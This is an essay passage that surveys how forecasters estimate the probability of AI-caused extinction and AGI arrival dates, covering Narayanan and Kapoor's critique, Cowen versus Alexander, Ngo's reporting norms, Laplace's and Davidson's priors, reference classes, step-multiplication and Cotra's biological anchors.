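In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue against relying on such credences in debates about AI regulation, where some people cite estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a forecaster can try to justify such an estimate to a sceptic by induction, deduction or personal judgement, and none of these works in this case.

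Induction means estimating a probability from past cases, as a car insurer does. An insurer's estimate might change by 20 per cent depending on which cases it uses, but it would still be good enough for setting prices. Forecasters of political events find it harder to choose a reference class, the group of past cases from which they take a base rate. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept, as Knight did, that the difference between such cases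 and car insurance is one of degree.

Deducing a probability requires a trustworthy model. Astronomers have one for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model for AI, where the unknowns concern how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

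The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, spent months estimating such risks and trying to persuade each other, but hardly anyone changed their mind. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer. They also argue that a good record on other questions can't make up for speculative reasoning on this one.

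They object to governments using such forecasts now, but not to the forecasts as academic work or as a help to companies making private decisions. They say that better evidence could in principle make the forecasts reliable. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's feeling that the probability is 10 per cent doesn't meet that standard. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would leave everyone who stood to benefit from those models worse off. They are happier with forecasts of nearer milestones, such as economic effects, where people can check who was right.

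A reader who commented on the essay asked whether the uncertainty also applies to arguments against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they can hardly know this if nobody can estimate the risk. A government that leaves AI alone is also relying on a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but people who think the danger is great may want to put the burden on developers instead, and facts about forecasting can't settle which side is right.

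Another commenter raised a problem that better evidence would not remove. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on us, so astronomers can estimate the danger if nobody acts, then how much a defence would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because only people can create the danger, and companies work on making AI controllable anyway because customers want products that do what they ask. A single figure for the chance of extinction therefore mixes the danger with a guess about how people will respond to it. Someone choosing a policy would need at least two figures, one with the policy and one without.

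### Reasons to give one anyway

Defenders of forecasting, some of whom work for the platforms that publish forecasts, reply that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in words that others understand differently. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes an experiment in which 23 NATO officers put percentages on phrases they might read in an intelligence report, such as "highly unlikely". For many of the phrases, their answers varied widely. Numbers don't completely solve this problem, because people can understand a figure and still disagree about whether it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who astonished experts by calling herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of catastrophe at only 15 per cent.

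Numbers also make it easier to notice a contradiction. Suppose a woman puts the chance of AI causing extinction at one in a million. She gives a 1 per cent chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent. The chance that the attack happens and extinction follows is 1 per cent times one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her original estimate for extinction from every cause involving AI. The contradiction would have been harder to notice if she had said "extremely unlikely", "unlikely" and "somewhat more worried".

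Defenders add that forecasts can be useful without a good reference class. The nuclear policy expert James Acton compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today to forecasting the 2024 American election using only the elections before 1804. He still thought it worth trying, partly because the attempt makes people ask useful questions, such as how a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would change the odds. Changes in a forecast can also be informative. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, newspaper readers had to weigh warnings from the American president against articles explaining why no invasion would happen. Over the same period, the combined forecast on the platform Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34 per cent on 15 December, 45 per cent on 28 January and 70 per cent on 11 February.

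Defenders chose this one success because it went well. Russia had already seized part of Ukraine in 2014, so the case supports giving probabilities for events that resemble earlier ones, but it is weak evidence about machines that have no predecessors.

The betting argument is meant to cover those too. Someone might offer a bet on whether a commercially viable fusion power plant will be operating by 2030, paying 100 to 1 on whichever side you choose. A person with no idea at all about future discoveries would not care which side to take, but nearly everyone takes "no". An observer can then estimate a person's credence by changing the odds, as Ramsey proposed in 1926. Someone who would risk $20 to win $1 on "no", but would not risk $50 to win $1, has a credence in fusion by 2030 of between about 2 and 5 per cent.

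A follower of Deutsch can accept the bet and still say that it reveals only a feeling. Reading about fusion for a month would change the feeling, but not the number of discoveries still missing. The 2030 question is also easy, because a power plant takes years to license and build, and a forecaster can nearly rule one out by then without predicting any discovery. If the deadline were 2100, many people would hesitate, and their answers might depend on their mood or the question's wording. The betting argument shows that total ignorance is rarer than people claim, but being willing to bet doesn't make a credence well founded.

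In *Knightian uncertainty* and the posts that led up to it, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2014) argues that Knightian uncertainty is no reason to treat credences differently. He was answering a friend who thought it called for a special way of making decisions. In the earlier posts, he says that the label covers two ordinary human limitations, which are that people fail to think of the right possibility and that they can't read an exact number off their own feelings. He might guess that a tyrannosaur skeleton was between 66 and 67 million years old, but he would be annoyed if someone asked for the year the animal died, let alone the minute. If the survival of the world depended on his choosing a minute, he would still choose one as well as he could, because he sees every decision as a kind of bet and thinks nobody can refuse them all.

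Soares is right that we must act, but a person can act without settling on a number. Someone can carry an umbrella without deciding whether the chance of rain is 30 or 50 per cent. Soares is also discussing a person's own decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing what a government may impose on others. Someone can consistently use a hunch of 10 per cent when choosing a career and think that a minister should not ban anything because of it.

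### Whether ignorance is reassuring

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Cowen, 2023) that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or of fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes they would bring. He thinks we are equally ignorant about AI and recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also warned that long arguments about the future tend to become gloomier, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a complicated society might adapt. He concluded that we should "take the plunge" and go ahead with AI.

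The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accused Cowen of reasoning that since we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He compared the situation to a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody could say what the aliens wanted, and nobody would find that comforting. Alexander couldn't tell exactly how Cowen got from ignorance to safety, so he looked at several possible arguments:

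- *Inventions have never killed everyone.* Of a hundred or so major inventions since farming began, none has wiped out humanity. But one can also count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species arose from an earlier one, and Alexander says that the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time. The first comparison gives a chance of about 0 per cent and the second about 100 per cent.
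- *Extinction is only one possibility among many.* If someone lists a hundred outcomes, extinction might seem to have a 1 per cent chance. But a person can lower that figure simply by splitting the harmless outcomes into more and more versions.
- *Nobody has proved that AI is dangerous.* Early in 2020, doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, and it did spread.

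These are good objections to the arguments, but Cowen denied making those arguments. In *Thursday assorted links* (Cowen, 2023), he called Alexander's account "a gross misrepresentation" and complained that it ignored Knightian uncertainty, competition with China and, above all, his point that AI was coming anyway. His complaint is partly fair, because he had written that the long period without radical technological change was ending whatever anyone did, so carrying on as before was not an option. His case for going ahead rests on that claim as much as on ignorance.

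But the claim is itself a forecast, and so are Cowen's beliefs that countries would not manage to cooperate on slowing AI down and that AI's good effects would considerably outweigh the bad. He may have good reasons for these views, but a radical agnostic isn't entitled to them. He seems to apply his agnosticism more to the pessimists' forecasts than to his own. His examples are also about long-run effects on society, and it is often easier to predict that a particular machine will fail. An engineer in 1960 could have found a flaw that would make a reactor melt down without being able to predict how nuclear power would change politics.

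Alexander is also wrong about what to do under total uncertainty. Asked whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words he made up, he would answer 50 per cent. By this rule, a person who knows nothing about a technology would have to give 50 per cent to its arriving by 2050 and 50 per cent to its arriving by 2100, which leaves no chance that it arrives between those dates. The answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, which is what Alexander objected to in counting scenarios. He puts the chance of AI causing extinction at 33 per cent, and says he got there by thinking about the question for a long time. Whether or not that figure is right, he could not have reached it from ignorance alone, and Cowen could not have reached his reassurance that way either.

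### Giving a range

A forecaster who finds one number too precise can use an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so a player can give that range. For a new technology, the forecaster has to judge where the range begins and ends. One way is to consider bets. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a crewed ship reaches another star by 2200. Someone who would buy the ticket for at most $1 and sell it for at least $10 has a range of 1 to 10 per cent.

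A range can show the difference between red and black in Ellsberg's urn, which a credence of 1/3 for each would hide. Ranges also let a forecaster compare events without giving either an exact probability. A crewed ship reaching another star by 2200 can't be more likely than a spacecraft of any kind doing so, however wide the ranges are. With two quite different technologies, a forecaster may have no basis for ranking one as more likely than the other or for calling them equally likely. Someone who gives each a single number has to do one or the other.

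Critics object that an honest range may be too wide to guide anyone. A person who knows almost nothing might say "between 0 and 100 per cent", and even strong evidence will not narrow this. Suppose an experiment succeeds, and success is ten times as likely when the technology will work as when it won't. By Bayes' rule, someone at 1 per cent should move to about 9 per cent, and someone at 50 per cent to about 91. But anyone extremely close to 0 or 100 stays close to it, so the range still runs from 0 to 100. To learn anything from evidence, the forecaster has to exclude the extremes at the start, which takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a single number and leaves two numbers to defend instead of one.

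These are reasons to use moderate ranges and to explain where the ends came from. A forecaster with two defensible models that give 10 and 40 per cent leaves out information by publishing only 25 per cent. Deciding what to do when different probabilities in the range justify opposite actions is a separate problem. Soares rejects one solution, his friend's rule of choosing the option with the best worst case.

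### Separating the model from the belief

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks many disagreements about AI risk start because people mean different things by a probability. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (Ngo, 2023) describes two ways of reporting one. Some people report what their model of the world implies, while others first adjust for what the model may have missed. Someone who can't imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate might put the chance of cooperation near zero without adjusting. The same person might say 10, 20 or 30 per cent after adjusting, because nobody understands the subject well enough to be sure.

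Conversations between these two kinds of people go badly. One says that AI has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. The other takes this as a claim to know the future with 90 per cent confidence, replies that nobody can do that, and never asks about the reasons for the estimate. Ngo writes that his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, kept running into this problem.

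For a fully adjusted answer, he suggests the form "X% yes, Y% no, Z% this is the wrong question to ask". A question can be wrong in several ways:

- It can be ambiguous. If someone in 1923 had asked whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years, it would be unclear what to answer for a future in which everyone lives as software.
- It can rest on a mistake, like a question about the weight of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was released in burning and that doesn't exist.
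- The answer can involve something the forecaster has no concept of. Someone asked two centuries ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 could have compared it with chemistry or medicine, but not with computer science, which is Ngo's answer.

Ngo argues that forecasters can put a number, Z, on what they can't foresee without contradicting themselves, because the number should come from the kind of evidence behind their model and not from the model's contents. A forecaster who has studied a subject for years and made several correct predictions about it can use a smaller Z than someone with a clever argument and no record. He admits that in practice people often add the Z to whichever answer they think doesn't need proving, which is convenient but hard to justify.

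The form also fits poorly with a good resolution rule. If the rule settles every case as true or false, nothing can resolve as "wrong question", and the forecaster has to divide the Z between yes and no. In the physics example, all of it belongs under "no", because a science nobody had thought of would still have beaten physics. The Z is most useful while people are still writing the question, since a large Z suggests they should define their terms better.

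Ngo's practical advice works without the three-part form. He recommends making claims about one's model where possible. For example, a pessimist could say that they can think of hardly any believable ways for humanity to survive, instead of announcing that everyone will die. The listener is then more likely to ask about those ways than to argue about whether anyone can know. Anyone who gives a number should say whether it allows for the model being wrong, for instance "90 per cent on my inside view, before allowing for things I haven't thought of".

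Some commenters on Ngo's post doubted that better wording would end these quarrels, because people really do disagree about how well anyone can foresee the effects of AI. Others pointed out that doubting a pessimistic model doesn't necessarily make someone an optimist. Someone whose model gives a 90 per cent chance of disaster, but who thinks the model may well be wrong, still has to say what to expect if it is. One of them proposed that forecasters also name the circumstances in which their model would fail. Listeners would then know what to watch for, though the forecaster can't list kinds of failure they have never imagined.

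### What a forecaster can report

The table shows how the views above lead to different answers about whether a spacecraft with a living person aboard will enter orbit around another star before 2200. The percentages only illustrate the form of each answer.

| View | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Popper and Deutsch | No probability. "Known physics allows the journey, but nobody has a suitable engine. A ship leaving in 2150 would have to average at least 8 per cent of the speed of light to arrive in time." |
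| Narayanan and Kapoor, if their argument about AI extends to starships | The evidence and reasoning, with forecasts of nearer milestones such as engine tests. A private investor may also want a number, but a government should not restrict anyone because of it. |
| Betting argument and Soares | "2 per cent, but I expect to change this a lot as I learn more." |
| Imprecise probability | "Between 0.1 and 10 per cent, and no more likely than the arrival of a spacecraft of any kind." |
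| Ngo | "I see almost no way to get there in time. Overall I'd say 3 per cent yes, 92 per cent no and 5 per cent wrong question, for example if the passenger is a digital copy of a person." |

A forecaster can combine several of these answers, for example by giving a range alongside a single best guess. The conditional statement about speed is useful even to readers who distrust the percentages. If a forecaster refuses to give any probability, nobody can later check whether the refusal was wise, whereas one who says 2 per cent on many such questions will eventually have a track record.

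## Making a first estimate when no path is known

When nobody knows the path to a technology, forecasters who give a number usually get it in one of four ways. They count the years in which people have failed to build it, look for similar cases, multiply the probabilities of the steps they can think of, or extrapolate a physical quantity until it reaches a level that looks sufficient. For AGI, these methods have produced estimates that differ by a factor of fifty.

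### Counting the years of failure

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Three sunrises in three days don't justify certainty about a fourth, even though the success rate is 100 per cent. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed chance of rising each day and that, before the first day, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The resulting estimate is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. After three sunrises, the chance of a fourth is therefore 4/5.

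This is the rule of succession. To apply it to a technology, a forecaster replaces days with years of failed effort.

1. After *n* years without success, the record with its two imaginary years contains one success in *n* + 2. The chance of failing again next year is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).
2. If next year fails too, the chance of failing in the year after is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on.
3. Multiplying *m* of these fractions cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).
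4. The chance of success within *m* years is whatever remains, which is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By 2026 that makes 70 years without AGI, so the chance of AGI within ten more is 10/81, or 12 per cent. Counting interstellar travel from Tsiolkovskiy's article of 1903 gives 123 years without success and a chance of 10/134, or 7.5 per cent. Nobody believes that a crewed ship has a 7.5 per cent chance of reaching another star by 2036, and nobody has started building one. The rule makes the two technologies look similar because its only input is the number of years. It leaves out physics and money, and treats a year of intense work the same as a year in which nobody tried.

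Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that the rule also goes wrong when no failures have yet been recorded. A forecaster using it in 1956 with one-year trials would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 per cent chance of arriving by 1966. The result also depends on the length of a trial, and there is no good reason to prefer one length to another. The chance of success in the first decade falls to 83 per cent with two-year trials and rises to 99 per cent with one-month trials.

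Davidson also counted the years without success, but he replaced the 50 per cent chance of success in the first year. He asked what someone isolated since 1956 should believe if they had since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI did not exist yet. That person would still know that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N* and *n* years have passed without success, Davidson's preferred version of the rule gives a chance of *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1) within the next *m* years. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2.

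Laplace's rule gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving between 2020 and the end of 2036. Davidson's central choice for *N* was 300, which gives 16/379, or 4 per cent. He thought any value from 100 to 1,000 was reasonable, which gives about 9 to 1 per cent.

The lower starting point also makes the failures count for less. Under Laplace's rule, 64 failures reduce the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66. With Davidson's central figure, they reduce it only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who never expected quick success learns little when it doesn't come. He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against its arrival by 2036. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by then much below 5 per cent must have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

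Davidson also tried counting trials by researchers' work and by computing power instead of by years. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain unusually many trials, and his central estimate rose to 8 per cent when he counted researchers' work and 15 per cent when he counted computing power. He then gave the three ways of counting equal weight, reserved a tenth of his initial weight for AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8 per cent. Other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 per cent.

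A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post explaining the report, objected that the "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson can answer that the first-trial probability only expresses how hard AGI looked beforehand, and that models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence give similar results after a few decades. But his method depends on that one probability, and he calls his arguments for it fairly weak. If a forecaster also uses 1/300 for starships, the chance of starships in the next ten years is 2.3 per cent, against 2.6 per cent for AGI. A first-trial probability of 1/100,000 would give a believable answer of about 0.01 per cent, but the forecaster would have to get that probability from physics and engineering.

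The 2.6 per cent estimate for AGI also leaves out everything AI systems have learned to do since 2021, because the person in isolation hears only that AGI has not arrived. As a final forecast for 2036, it would therefore be badly out of date. Davidson listed this omission among the method's weaknesses and meant his result as a starting point, to be revised using evidence of what AI systems have learned to do.

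### Choosing comparable cases

Davidson took his starting chance from reference classes and illustrated the method with made-up numbers. If researchers solve a quarter of hard problems in computer science within 20 years, the chance of AGI in the first year should be about 1/61. If scientific fields have at least a 5 per cent chance of reaching an ambitious goal within 50 years, it should be at least about 1/950. AGI belongs to both classes, and the two figures differ by a factor of about fifteen.

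Starting from similar cases has a good record where such cases exist. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that it produces more realistic estimates than reasoning from the details of one's own project, and Tetlock found that the best forecasters usually begin with a base rate and then adjust it. It is less clear that this method works for something unprecedented.

In 2023 Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried it on the chance that superhuman AGI would cause human extinction. For each class he collected several frequencies and took a weighted average. These are the averages for a period of fifty years:

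| Reference class | What he counted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Other species that died out | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | Human extinctions, of which there have been none | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Cars, drugs and other goods with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Critical incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% |
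| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

The average for intelligent species, a comparison like the one Alexander put to Cowen, is more than a thousand times the average for other alleged threats. Freitas-Groff's estimate for extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes.

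The estimate also depends on choices made within a class. Because the record of inventions contains no extinctions, the estimate for that class depends on the forecaster's prior assumptions. Freitas-Groff used a relative of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record. This gives 6.3 per cent for no extinctions in 7 cases and 0.6 per cent for none in 81, close to the two ends of his range for this class. A forecaster can therefore lower the estimate tenfold from the same history by counting individual inventions instead of grouping them into a few broad categories.

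The type of average makes a similar difference. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent is about 5 per cent, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1 per cent. For the intelligent species, the arithmetic mean was 6.7 per cent and the geometric mean 0.5 per cent.

Critics call such exchanges "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replied that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low figure. This is a good defence of making the comparisons, but not a reason to treat the average as the probability. The average depends on how many classes of each kind he happened to include and on weights he chose by intuition. He called the work rough and advised against taking it as the final word.

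### Multiplying the necessary steps

A forecaster who distrusts comparisons can list what would have to happen, estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeed, and multiply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The contest's definition of AGI was AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges put the chance of such AI by 2043 at about 10 to 45 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the definition to include physical work and set the maximum cost at $25 an hour.

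| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
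| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The final estimate is 0.4 per cent, though none of the individual estimates looks extreme except perhaps the 16 per cent for costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based the 16 per cent on a comparison with the brain. They judged the hardware of the time to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expected it to improve by no more than about a hundredfold within 15 years. They were very unsure how much computation AGI would need.

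Small changes to every probability in the list can greatly change the product. Ten steps at 60 per cent each give 0.6 per cent, ten at 80 per cent give 11 per cent, and ten at 90 per cent give 35 per cent. Few people can reliably tell a 60 per cent chance from an 80 per cent chance when judging something that has never happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities produces low odds "by construction", and they identified two mistakes that would make the result unfair.

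One mistake is to treat related steps as independent. Two unrelated steps with a 50 per cent chance each have a 25 per cent chance of both succeeding, but if both depend on the same discovery, the chance is close to 50 per cent. AI that learns faster than people might also help to design cheaper chips and better robots, so success at the second step should raise the chances at the next two. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to allow for this by assuming that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories far faster than ours does, and would also face more regulation and a greater danger of war. This is the right procedure, but it is hard to follow consistently. For the last row, a forecaster has to estimate how likely a depression is to cause a delay in a world where nine unprecedented things have already gone well.

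The other mistake is to leave out routes that avoid one of the steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote "We believe we are innocent of both sins", because they had described the steps too broadly to depend on any particular design. They acknowledged one restrictive assumption, that the AI would almost certainly run on ordinary semiconductor chips. Broad steps leave out fewer routes, but they could check their list only against routes they had thought of. The estimate also depends on the definition. Someone interested only in cognitive work doesn't need the robots, and removing that step raises the estimate to nearly 0.7 per cent.

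Listing more hurdles lowers an estimate, but a forecaster who lists routes instead can inflate it by adding speculative ones. Ten independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A forecaster can do the calculation both ways and look for the assumption that explains the difference.

AI's progress since 2023 does not by itself refute the essay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected "stunning advancements", and said that neither language models that write as well as people nor self-driving vehicles that replace every human driver would count as transformative AGI on their own. Their method usefully lets a reader update the estimate one step at a time. Someone who now regards the first two steps as certain would get 1.7 per cent from the remaining eight, and would then have to examine the cost estimate to raise the figure much further.

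### Anchoring on the brain

Forecasters of AI and spaceflight have also extrapolated measurable quantities, such as the speed of spacecraft. AI forecasters usually extrapolate computing power. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, projected when computers would match it, and predicted AGI in 2010. Supercomputers reached his figure in about 2008, but AGI did not follow. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Moravec had by then moved his date to 2040, and that Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach in about 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

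Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy used a more elaborate version. She estimated the computation needed to train an AI, where Moravec had considered only the computation needed to run one. Her method, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an article on Scott Alexander's blog, and in his later writing about it, went roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how much computation the brain does.
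2. Estimate how much computation it would take, with current methods, to train a neural network that does as much.
3. Reduce this requirement each year, because researchers find algorithms that need less computation for the same result.
4. Forecast how much computation developers will buy as chips get cheaper and budgets grow.
5. Find the year in which the computation they can buy matches the requirement.

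Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, which she called "biological anchors". Some were based on the human brain and differed in whether an AI would have to learn to plan over seconds or over years. An extreme one assumed training would take as much computation as the brains of all animals did during evolution, most of it done by tiny worms called nematodes. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

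Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the anchors might be irrelevant to the real path. Evolution and engineers use computation so differently, he argued, that knowing how much evolution needed barely helps predict how much engineers will need. Similarly, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. In his view, the date depends on how much people know about building minds and how much computation they need at each level of knowledge, and nobody can graph either. He also expected researchers to look for new methods if the existing ones would take until the 2050s, which was a reason to expect AGI sooner.

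By 2026 Cotra's date looked late to many people who follow AI closely. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, finds that she predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation quite well, but made a large error about algorithms. She assumed that their efficiency would improve by about 30 per cent a year, and it actually improved by about 200 per cent. Over five years, the assumed rate multiplies the value of each unit of computation by about 4, while the actual rate multiplies it by 243.

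Cotra had relied mainly on one study of six image-recognition systems built between 2012 and 2019. In that study, the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She guessed that progress on a transformative AI would be slower, and warned readers that "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like the study's. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of the halving time for language models, which range from six to eight months.

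A simplified calculation shows how much the assumed growth rate matters. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much, after allowing for better algorithms. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, roughly as Cotra assumed, it reaches that level in about 22 years, in 2042. At the 10.7-fold growth that Astral Codex Ten gives as the actual rate, it takes 12 years, until 2032. Cotra's own model gave a date later than 2042 because it was more complicated, with growth that slowed over time.

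In 2025 John Crox made a similar correction to a 2023 model by Davidson, which built on Cotra's and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* moved the date at which AI could automate the whole economy from about 2040 to about 2030. Newer growth rates alone moved it to late 2034. The rest of the change came from his estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. He said this estimate was hard to ground in data.

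These corrections do not settle whether the anchors were sound. Alexander thinks the method did well apart from one bad input, since AI progress has been smooth and the extreme anchors cancelled each other out. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, disagrees. It compares Cotra's average to an economic forecast that includes a 10 per cent chance of the Second Coming and a 10 per cent chance of aliens sharing their technology. Even if the two cancelled out, a prime minister would have good reason to doubt the remaining 80 per cent. The commenter David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, found a similar weakness elsewhere in the report. Cotra had judged how far AI algorithms fell short of the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer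 twenty years earlier or later, so they were weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

The two sides also disagree about whether the new methods Yudkowsky expected have appeared. Since 2024 developers have improved results by letting "reasoning models" compute for longer before they answer, a method Cotra's model did not include. Alexander considers this change too small to count, but according to the reply it explains a large part of the recent acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. This supports the reply's view that the change is important, though Alexander would also expect a smooth rise.

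A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had kept Cotra's date far enough away to seem respectable, and noticed that her later revisions moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Alexander answered that she had little choice about the input that went wrong, because only one suitable study existed. The commenter replied that Cotra had shortened her forecast in 2022 by changing several other inputs. Outsiders can't tell what influenced her, but a model with this many adjustable inputs makes it easy for its maker to reach an answer that feels reasonable.

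Nobody has built AGI by the report's definition, so the report's central number, the computation required, is still untested. The corrected date of about 2030 agrees with many current forecasts, but this is weak confirmation because some of those forecasts come from models derived from the report's own. The newer models mostly no longer use the brain as an anchor. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that sets the requirement from the length of the software tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR. It forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved the group's forecasts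 slightly earlier again. Cotra, who now works at METR, has also continued to find progress faster than she expected. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January forecasts for AI's programming abilities already seemed much too conservative a month later.

### Combining estimates that disagree

Before combining estimates, a forecaster should check that they are for the same event. Davidson's 8 per cent by 2036 and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4 per cent by 2043 cannot both be right if they mean the same thing by AGI, because a later deadline cannot lower the chance. Davidson's AGI only has to do cognitive tasks, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also require robots and enough chips to do most of the world's work. Some of the disagreement would disappear if they used the same definition.

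The next step is to give more weight to methods that fit what has already happened, as Davidson did with his different ways of counting. The calculation is simple for two versions of his rule. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal trust in Laplace's version and the version with a first-year chance of 1/300.

1. Laplace's version gave a 1 in 71 chance, or 1.4 per cent, of going 70 years without AGI. The other version gave 81 per cent.
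2. AGI did not arrive in those 70 years, so the forecaster multiplies each version's weight by these figures. Laplace's version keeps only 1.7 per cent of the total weight.
3. For the next ten years, Laplace's version gives 12 per cent and the other gives 2.6 per cent. With the new weights, the combined estimate is 2.8 per cent.

A plain average of the two would have been 7.5 per cent. This step works only for methods that give probabilities for past years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list gives no probability for the years before 2023, so a forecaster has to weight it by judgement.

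The forecaster also needs to choose how to average. If exactly one method is right and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean is correct. A forecaster who equally trusts a method that gives 20 per cent and one that gives 0.4 per cent then gets 10.2 per cent, nearly all of it from the higher estimate. The geometric mean, 2.8 per cent in this case, is easier to defend when both methods are noisy attempts to measure the same thing and each is about as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

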